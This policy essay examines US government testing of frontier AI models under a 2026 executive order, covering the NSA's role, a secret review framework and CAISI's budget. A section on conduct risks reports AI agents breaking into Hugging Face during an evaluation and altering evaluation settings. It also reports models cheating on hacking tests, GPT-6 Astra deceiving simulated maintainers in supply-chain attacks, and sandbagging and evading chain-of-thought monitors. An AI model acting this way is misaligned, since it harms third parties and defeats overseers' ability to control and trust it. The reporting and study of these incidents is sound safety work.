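The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some people in industry wanted 14 days, and the White House settled on 30. The White House also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. The signed order has the secretary act through the director of NIST, so NIST, which had run the government's tests since 2024, seems to have gained its role only in the final revision.

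### What the NSA brings, and what it wants

The NSA makes its case on its AI security centre's web page by citing its knowledge of threats, its technical talent and a "hacker mindset". This is a good argument for this kind of test, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones knows which software flaws matter and which a competent defender would catch. A benchmark built from that knowledge would have to be classified, and CAISI leads only unclassified testing.

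The choice also largely continued earlier policy. In October 2024, the Biden administration had assigned the NSA classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The 2026 order added the power to set a threshold.

A more dramatic explanation circulated in June. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos took only hours to break into nearly all of "our classified systems". According to Defense One (2026), an American official later told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of a red-team exercise on internal networks. An authorised red team may start with access that a foreign hacker lacks, so the story is poor evidence of what Mythos could do from outside, but it does suggest that the NSA had first-hand experience of the model.

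The NSA also has its own interest in early access because it uses these models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that by August the agency was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

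The NSA has mixed motives as a tester because it is also a customer. A model that is very good at breaking into networks would worry the people who defend American hospitals but appeal to those who spy on foreign governments. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has skewed a result for this reason, but CAISI does not spy, so its scientists would not face the same temptation.

### Section 3, step by step

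The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defence. Section 2 directs agencies to protect government networks and to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches. The White House launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July.

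Section 3 covers the models themselves. It gave the Treasury, the defence department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

The agencies must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order names no other kind of ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

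The same process determines how capable a model must be before it is a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and others in the defence department. Read strictly, this wording gives the director the power to set the threshold but does not specify who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Defense One interprets it to mean that the director also decides on individual models, which is probably how it works in practice, since the scores are classified.

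A company could work out for itself whether it had crossed the threshold in Biden's order by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run. State laws in California, New York and Illinois also use computing power to define the models they cover, as the law firm Mintz (2026) points out. A developer can't test its own model against a secret hacking benchmark, so it has to ask whether the model is covered.

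First, the voluntary framework allows a developer to ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the definition. The developer could ask well before the model is finished, which would give the NSA more warning than a test in the last days before a launch.

The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Much of the reporting counts the 30 days back from public release instead. For example, a company might plan to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch, the NSA's access could not begin until 2 October, a day after the banks received the model.

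The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the framework as the order describes it. The order also doesn't specify when the period should start if a company has no trusted partners and releases its model straight to the public.

Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. The conditions on use may be the most important, because the NSA also conducts operations against foreign networks. The order leaves the terms to the framework, which could either forbid or permit such operations with a model the agency received for testing.

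Developers and the government jointly choose which trusted partners also get early access to the model. The stated aims are "secure innovation" and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Early access is meant to give defenders a head start, so that a power company, for example, can use the model to find and patch flaws in its own systems before criminals can use it to look for them. The choice also determines which of a developer's customers get the model first.

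Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence, so it is weaker than the explicit prohibition Defense One describes. It does not restrict powers that agencies hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

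Like the AI Action Plan, section 3 has no procedure for a bad result.

### NIST's smaller part

The order doesn't mention CAISI. The three departments must consult NIST's director, among other officials, on section 3 as a whole, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST's director about the threshold. This differs greatly from the AI Action Plan, issued less than a year earlier.

| | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
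|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Hacking ability |
| Who leads | CAISI, with help from expert agencies | Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency |
| NIST's part | Runs the evaluations through CAISI | Gives advice through its director |
| Who sets a threshold | Nobody | The NSA's director |
| Time with the model | Not specified | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
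| Deadline for the agencies | None | 60 days |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |

The order did not cancel CAISI's own agreements with developers. Tom's Hardware had noted in May that any new review would run alongside those agreements and that nobody had explained how the two would fit together, and the order didn't explain it either. Two groups of government testers could end up checking a developer's strong new model for the same hacking skills, and one group would be unable to tell the developer how the scoring works.

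The change caused friction. Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July and September, so the pause either was short or did not apply to them.

### The unpublished framework

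On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. The official would not describe its contents and said the administration would not "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff took companies through the framework. The order did not require the White House to release it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff had no plan to do so, citing three people familiar with the discussions.

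Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor reported on the morning of the meeting that those companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the White House revised the draft after hearing from the companies that commented. Semafor also said the framework would probably mirror reviews already under way.

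Critics of the secrecy came from across the political spectrum. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not know the criteria, the companies covered or the trusted partners. Smaller developers worried that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. On 9 September, more than two dozen groups from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation posted as *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups thank the administration for its efforts on safety before asking for transparency. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

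Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group says it wants only the unclassified terms (who takes part, on what conditions, and how the government chooses the trusted partners), not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

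The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long, with almost all of the text blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus learned little from it except that two White House technology officials had been part of the conversation (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government had agreed in September to produce documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October it refused to release anything more. By early November it had still not published the framework.

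The refusal was more informative than the release, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of 30 records, which come to 60 pages:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, with discussion of legal authority
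- 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, citing the exemption for classified information. This seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Parts of the document may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified it later.

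There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since a developer who knew the exact test could train a model to score just under the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the conditions for taking part, such as how long the government keeps a model or what it may do with one, because knowing them would not help anyone cheat on a hacking test. Keeping those conditions secret may also reduce participation, because companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for terms they haven't seen. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports this concern from people in industry.

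### Who takes part, and has any release been late?

The government has not published a list of participants. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Taking part may mean only attending the meetings. Nvidia, for example, mainly makes chips, and its chief executive advocates open models, which the White House told developers in August it would leave out of the scheme.

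On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." He described many conversations with frontier companies but did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. As Defense One noted, "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving it for security tests. Only the last is clearly part of a testing programme, so Kosiba's remark is better evidence that the NSA wants access than that the framework is operating.

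The withheld messages are better evidence that part of the system was running. The government was naming approved partners for a covered model by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. It said the names came from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office, so it seems that companies proposed customers and officials cleared them.

No public evidence shows that the framework has delayed a release. Three episodes from that summer come close:

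- The June export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline, along with its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. But Fable 5 was already on sale, and the Commerce Department acted under export law, before the framework existed.
- Mythos 5 came back first for a limited group of trusted partners. The government chose them, according to Protect Democracy, and did not publish its criteria.
- In late June OpenAI agreed privately to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted, Protect Democracy alleges. It pleads this "on information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something it has not proved. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, so if that was the model in question, the limit lasted only a few weeks.

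In July a news report said that future launches might need explicit government approval of each participating partner. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases and that testing is voluntary, according to Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. The reply did not address approval of partners, and the messages to companies suggest that officials were by then approving them.

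### Voluntary on paper, compulsory in practice?

Lawyers writing on Mondaq argue that taking part "may prove closer to de facto mandatory" because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The Next Web similarly argues that a company can't publicly challenge a threshold it can't see. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes furthest, saying that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products.

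The argument about reputation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A bank may hesitate to buy a model whose developer refused a security test, and the White House can publicize a refusal. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House pressed Meta in June to join the reviews, after OpenAI, Google and others had submitted their latest models. Two months later Meta was on AI Now's list. But Meta had held out for some time without any publicly known penalty, and it may have joined for its own reasons.

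Contracts seem to give the government more leverage. It is a large customer, and Trump's memorandum of 5 June made companies that sell it AI for national security more accountable. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August technology companies were pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts while they worked with the White House on secret safety measures. But the order does not make testing a condition of any contract.

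Anthropic, the one company the defence department tried to punish, came out of it fairly well. The supply-chain label was a penalty for limiting military uses and had nothing to do with testing. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of it. The NSA went on using Anthropic's models, and an agency that needs those models is in a weak position to threaten a boycott. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May officials were planning a new contract with Anthropic that left out the "any lawful use" language and barred use of the model on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted the contract to serve as a template for other companies.

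The opposite argument is that the scheme adds no legal power, which is correct as a reading of the order. The law firm Faegre Drinker writes that developers have the opportunity "but not the obligation" to give access. A developer whose model is designated a covered frontier model takes on no duty and faces no fine for refusing. Trump also cited only his general authority as president, whereas Biden's reporting duty rested on a specific statute, the Defense Production Act. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework, the only record the government identified was the May draft of the order. The group treats the lack of a statute as a scandal, but it is also a reason to think that a company could refuse and win in court.

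This argument leaves out the export controls. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June to comply with its directive, using an authority it had never before used to control access to an AI model. Besides stopping sales, barring foreign nationals from a model essentially stops the company's research, according to Helen Toner of Georgetown University, because so many AI researchers are foreign. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* quotes her warning that the approach was probably unsustainable. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in the meantime, so the controls also hurt the agencies that rely on the models. A company planning its next launch would still have to take the possibility of new controls seriously.

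On balance, the evidence suggests that testing is compulsory in practice for the few companies with the strongest closed models, mainly because of export law rather than contracts or reputation. The NSA's role adds little to this pressure, and the Commerce Department could have issued the same directive even if Trump had never signed the June order. The scheme does seem voluntary for smaller developers, since the White House has not shown most of them the terms. No leading company is known to have openly refused to take part. If one had, and the public could see what happened next, the case that testing is compulsory for these companies would be much firmer.

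## Which risks does testing for national security leave out?

Federal testers mainly look for ways a hostile person or state could use an AI model to do harm. They have published much less about harmful things a model might do without being told to. CAISI's tasks also leave out discrimination, most harm to consumers and effects on work. The table lists the official texts and published tests that support this summary.

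| Coverage | Risk | Official text | Federal test published since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Cyberattack | Lutnick's six tasks, the AI Action Plan, Executive Order 14409 | Hacking tests of Chinese models |
| Covered | Biological and chemical weapons | Lutnick's six tasks, the AI Action Plan | GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions |
| Covered | Foreign influence | Lutnick's six tasks, the AI Action Plan | Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking |
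| In part | Models acting against instructions | The plan's passage on control research, the October 2026 incident practices | None on harmful acts, though CAISI has studied cheating in agent tests |
| In part | Loss of human control | The same two texts | None |
| In part | AI speeding up AI research | Not among Lutnick's six tasks | None directly, though CAISI tests software engineering |
| Left out | Discrimination | In Biden's revoked order, absent from the six tasks | None |
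| Left out | Consumer harm | Privacy was in the 2024 memorandum, absent from the six tasks | None |
| Left out | Effects on work | In Biden's revoked order; the plan offers training instead | None |

Whether testing covers a risk often depends on who the attacker is. CAISI treats it as foreign influence when a Chinese model repeats Communist Party propaganda, but has no matching task for an American model that misinforms American voters. UK AISI published a large study of chatbots and voters in September 2025, and another in December on how conversational AI persuades people.

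The focus on misuse predates the Trump administration. Under Biden, the institute's draft guidelines for developers covered how to manage misuse, and NIST added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on hacking. But the old institute also tested for one of the risks in the middle group when it measured in 2024 how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 could improve a machine-learning model, an early sign of whether AI might speed up its own development. If it did, new abilities could arrive faster than officials could test for them. CAISI has not published a test of that kind since. The British institute, AISI, still tracks simplified versions of AI research and self-replication (a model copying itself onto other computers) in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which also has chapters on loss of control and effects on society.

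Some supporters of the AI Action Plan expected its testing to cover more than misuse. Brandie Nonnecke wrote *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the lobby group that had welcomed CAISI's survival. According to Nonnecke, the plan's evaluations would assess how models might be misused "or behave unpredictably". The plan's passage on interpretability partly supports that reading, but its passage on testing lists only hacking, weapons and foreign influence.

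### Discrimination, consumer harm and work

In the plan, "bias" means political slant. The plan would have the government buy only "objective" language models, and Nonnecke warned that officials could use such vague wording to suppress valid ethical safeguards. Nonnecke also thought the plan's limits on funding for states with burdensome AI laws might penalise those with stronger civil rights protections. If so, federal policy would drop tests for discrimination and also discourage states from addressing it.

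A reasonable argument for leaving discrimination to others is that it depends heavily on how someone uses a model. A laboratory test of a general-purpose model can't establish whether a particular employer's hiring tool rejects more women than it should. Someone has to test the tool itself, with realistic applicants, and a regulator that enforces employment law is better placed to do that than a measurement agency.

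The defence is weaker for consumer harm, because millions of people use the same chatbot directly. For now the public relies on the developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's September model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of tests on protecting users under 18, including areas related to self-harm such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges. No published federal test checks these results. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after the card came out, because it had set up the test wrongly. Outside testing would provide another chance to catch such mistakes.

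CAISI has done some work on monitoring AI systems after their release, when most consumer harm would appear. In 2025 it held three workshops and reviewed the literature on the subject. The resulting report, by NIST (2026), lists gaps and open questions, and records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. The report is groundwork for a monitoring system that CAISI has not yet built.

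The plan proposes AI education and training from school through university, but doesn't assign CAISI to measure how AI affects workers. In February 2026, UK AISI reported a pilot study, alongside the British government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI models raise productivity on common workplace tasks. UK AISI has "security" in its name, so the word alone doesn't explain the American omissions.

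### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of 2026 raised the most concern about the middle group. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, though their task was only to complete the evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. OpenAI said five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed evaluation settings.

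No published federal test had checked an American model for this kind of conduct. CAISI may have done so privately, but public information suggests it did not. The CAISI section of GPT-5.5's system card was about biology, and the classified process under Executive Order 14409 measures hacking ability. Even after the break-in, OpenAI said in August that government agencies and safety organisations would test Astra's "capabilities".

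A good test of hacking ability might have shown OpenAI that its agents could break into a site like Hugging Face, but it would not have shown that they would try to do so during an exam that had nothing to do with the company.

The joint British and American test that summer had the same limit, since it covered only Kimi K3's hacking ability and safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks "when directed to do so and given initial network access". The most capable American models completed the attack on the simulated company network in six or seven of ten attempts. That attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Both findings concern how well a model carries out an attack it was ordered to make, and the published results don't measure whether any model went beyond its orders.

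### Britain's tests of conduct

UK AISI, the British partner, was already measuring this on its own. Two days before the joint assessment came out, it published a study of cheating in its hacking tests. All five American models in the study tried to get around the rules, at rates that The Decoder reports ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI found that when asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was not a reliable check. Cheating can also distort measurements of capability, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut can get credit for a skill it lacks.

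In December 2025 the UK government reported that no model in UK AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". But in August 2026 UK AISI disclosed an incident in its own hacking tests. It had run one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. UK AISI recorded 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its hacking filters off, took the other two. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

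By then such cases were becoming familiar. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) called the incident part of a "growing string of disclosures", and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* described it as part of a growing problem with controlling AI. The British institute pointed to incidents in testing by Anthropic, OpenAI and, according to news reports, Meta.

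The institute then tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before OpenAI released it, this time without any connection to real systems. Other language models simulated the outside world (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The testers asked Astra only to complete a hacking evaluation, and they watched for supply-chain attacks on projects outside the task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

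In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. In its attacks, Astra deceived the software's simulated maintainers. It often asked for permission first, but the only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as a yes even after noting that no human had written it.

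Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, the testers told Astra more plainly that anything not on the list was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (95% Wilson interval about 39% to 65%) to 4 of 49 (about 3% to 19%). Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, although runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. Vague instructions therefore caused much of the behaviour, and developers could start giving clearer ones straight away. But Astra still attacked strangers' software in 8% of runs after a plain warning, so it still needs supervision.

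The testers switched off OpenAI's hacking filters, which are designed to block unsanctioned activity, so the 29.2% figure measures what Astra attempts without them. Ordinary users would get the model with those filters on. The institute also said that Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. A model may be more likely to attack if it detects that its targets are simulated. But the July break-in and the institute's own incident involved real targets, so simulation can't fully explain such behaviour.

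The findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's system card of 3 September, in which the company described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Both results could be right. OpenAI simulated coding work, where a model may seldom gain much from attacking anyone, while the British institute set a hacking evaluation. Astra is also a much stronger hacker than Sol, so it may complete attacks that Sol would attempt and fail.

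On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The British government's result, which came out 25 days after the card, shows how much the setting matters. Without this check by a foreign government, the public would have had only the American company's favourable comparison.

### The case for staying narrow

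Supporters of a narrow focus can argue that the threats it covers are easier to measure than "loss of control", which is much vaguer. A model either finds the hidden flag in a hacking puzzle or doesn't, so people with different views can agree on the score. This argument has been weaker since 2026, because the British tests count unauthorised acts over a known number of runs, much as CAISI counts solved puzzles.

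A model may act differently when it recognises a test. This weakens tests of capability as well as tests of conduct, because capability tests assume that the model is trying. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers instructed it to. It also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of trouble. OpenAI relied largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. Still, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) sensibly concludes that some techniques for understanding and controlling models may become less reliable. Even testers who care only about hacking and weapons have to study a model's conduct,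 because the model might hide what it can do.

The need for classified knowledge is a stronger reason to keep testing narrow. Many outside researchers can study discrimination or effects on work, but few can work with classified facts about weapons, so a small centre should probably focus on work that nobody else can do. This doesn't settle whether it should also test for misbehaving agents. The knowledge needed for those tests is mostly unclassified, but government testers get frontier models before release with the filters off, and few outsiders do.

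The remaining argument is political. Nonnecke judged that many of the plan's provisions reflected an emerging bipartisan consensus, but that its conditions on "objective" models and state funding risked dividing the parties. By the same logic, a centre that tested for discrimination could become a target whenever power changed hands. That is a fair reason for caution about the dropped group, though such caution somewhat disadvantages the people those harms affect. It has little bearing on the middle group, because whether an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network without orders is not an obviously partisan question.

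### When nobody misuses the model

The main objection to testing only for national security risks is that a model can pass a test of misuse and then misbehave without being prompted. This hardly matters for weak models, because a model that can't break into a network when a tester tells it to can't do so on its own initiative either. In November 2024, UK AISI published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it lacks offensive hacking skills.

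The reasoning fails once a model has those skills. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A capability test can confirm that such a model would be dangerous in a criminal's hands, but it can't show what the model will do for an honest user. Better tests of safeguards would address only part of this problem, because many of them start from a malicious request, while in the British simulations the model launched an attack that its legitimate request hadn't called for.

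Testing before release also misses what happens inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in took place during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so a government test in the last weeks before a launch would not have prevented it. OpenAI now says severe cyber harm could come from malicious users or from unauthorised acts by the model, and that it needs to guard against both during development as well as before release.

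OpenAI has changed its internal practice accordingly. According to the Astra system card, a model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it, its internal use is restricted at first, and monitors watch all work in which it uses tools and can page a human. OpenAI paused work that did not meet the new rules. These measures are substantial if OpenAI applies them as described, but no federal tester is publicly known to have checked whether it does.

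The June order lets developers request an assessment of an unfinished model, but the assessment measures hacking ability, and developers don't have to request one.

### Has "security" stretched to cover loss of control?

On 16 October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers incidents in which AI systems "do not act as intended or authorized". The guidance especially concerns models that are still unreleased or have reduced safeguards, according to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026).

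The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents counts as a control incident because, as far as is known, no one told the agents to do it. It would not have counted mainly as one if the agents had been obeying a command that an outsider had hidden in a web page.

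This extends what the government means by security. The agencies explain that in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. The harm need not involve hacking. Their examples include an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves physical machinery.

The advice includes serious precautions against misbehaviour by agents. Companies should give agents only the access they need, restrict communication between them, and have a quick way to shut them down. They should also expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses "frequently", and pay particular attention to ways a model's parameters could be copied. Such copying has long concerned people who worry about losing control of AI. The NSA (2026), which usually deals with foreign spies and hackers, announced that it had joined in giving the advice.

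The practices also include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism seems too strong, since the practices include this coordination as well as a channel for reports from outsiders. But every practice is voluntary, so the guidance gives a company no right to be told that an agent has broken into its systems. The agencies also left a common severity scale for future work, so developers could still reasonably disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report.

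The change had begun before the summer's incidents. The AI Action Plan called for preparations "if systems fail", a phrase that Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on 14 May with more than 400 participants. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) presented the findings, which cover harm from malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse. The plan's passage on incidents was broader than its passage on testing, and officials used it to address risks that the testing passage didn't name.

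Testing lags behind the guidance. The October practices cover what companies should do about agents that exceed their instructions, but they do not commit CAISI to measuring how often new models exceed theirs.

The new definition also doesn't cover AI that speeds up AI research at its developer's request. An agent that designs a better successor when asked has followed its instructions, so there is no control incident to report, no matter how quickly it produces the successor.

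## Does the testing centre have the means and the independence to do the work?

CAISI has capable scientists but far too little money for its tasks, and no founding law protects it from political control. Congress allocates it about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. Three people led the centre between April and July 2026, and in June White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on models.

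### The budget

Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, Federal Budget IQ reports. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the centre. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, traces the same ceiling back to fiscal 2024, the centre's first budget. Since then the centre has taken on 16 actions from the AI Action Plan, including the tests of Chinese models.

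The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for updating government computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* spreads the loan over two years and estimates the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. By that count, the British institute has almost six times as much money, while the Associated Press, which leaves out the loan, says it has eight times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

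Agencies usually have to repay the fund in full within five years. By November 2025, NIST had received almost 60% of the money and repaid 20%, but Egan and colleagues could not tell which account the repayments came from. If NIST takes them from CAISI's own appropriation, the loan only lets the centre spend its future funding early. Repaying $10 million in equal instalments over five years would cost $2 million a year, a fifth of that appropriation.

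Two outside groups have estimated what the centre needs. Egan and colleagues, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worked out the cost of a staff of 100. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre, "CAISI+", that would also handle emergencies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed funding of $100 million a year.

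| Budget | Amount a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation | Up to $10 million | All its current tasks |
| CAISI with the loan, 2026 | About $15 million | The same |
| Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million | 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, $5 million for computing |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff and a high-security computing site |
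| Obernolte's proposal | $100 million | The centre's duties under a bill in the House |

Egan and colleagues estimate that each employee costs about $342,000, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computing or travel. That is fewer than two people for each of the Action Plan's 16 actions, even if no one worked on the agreements with developers.

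The federation's set-up costs are high because it wants the centre to have its own computers, cut off from the internet and able to withstand attacks by foreign governments. Some tests need a copy of a model's parameters, which spies would want to steal. The federation argues that the centre could not hold such copies safely without a site like this. The site would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. Egan and colleagues' plan doesn't include such a site. It assigns ten people to monitor Communist Party influence in models, the same number as for hacking or for biology.

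Both groups favour a bigger centre, so their estimates may be too high, but even the lower estimate is nearly six times the current appropriation. Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knows exactly how much CAISI needs, but called $20 million a year "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee took up a bill that would cut funding for NIST, the centre's parent agency, by about $160 million from the year before, to around $1 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The cut would not necessarily fall on CAISI, but it would make it harder for NIST to give the centre extra money.

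### The staff

CAISI's headcount does not seem to be public. Transformer reports only that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Fortune (2025) relayed reports in February that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and concluded that the institute was "effectively done for". The institute survived, but the Associated Press confirms that it has since lost staff.

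Those who remain have a good reputation. Transformer says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 also suggest a small team can do serious work.

The British institute finds more vulnerabilities than CAISI, or at least gets more credit for them. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI's smaller size probably explains part of the difference. It may also have reported flaws that the companies did not publish.

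### Three heads in four months

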